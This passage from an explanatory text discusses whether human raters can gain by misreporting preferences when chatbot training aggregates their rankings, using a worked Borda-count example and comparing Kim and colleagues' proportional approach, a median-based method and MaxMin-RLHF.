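Kim and colleagues reach a less comforting result because they assume that the system always produces the reply with the highest score. Suppose 55 raters rank three replies X, Y, Z and the other 45 rank them Y, X, Z. In the Borda count, X beats Y by 155 points to 145. If the 45 pretend to prefer Z to X, X drops to 110 points and Y wins, so the minority gets its favourite reply every time.

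To limit this, Kim and colleagues use the comparisons to estimate how many people could have each reply as their favourite, and have the chatbot produce replies in roughly those proportions. The most a group can gain by lying then depends on its size, though individuals may still have some reason to lie.

Wojtowicz and colleagues attribute another approach to Kleine Buening and colleagues. It takes a median of estimates, much like the majority vote on what counts as enough, instead of fitting one model to all the ratings. It is only approximately strategyproof.

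MaxMin-RLHF may be open to a different kind of manipulation. A group can't report a low level directly, but it could lower its estimated reward by rejecting the kinds of replies the chatbot already gives, and the next adjustments would then favour it. Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments don't test this, because their simulated raters followed preferences the researchers had set.

All these results concern what raters could gain by lying, not how often they lie. A lie can also fail if others lie too. In the Borda example, if the 55 also pretend to prefer Z to the other group's favourite, X wins again with 110 points, and Z comes second with 100, although everyone truly ranks Z last.
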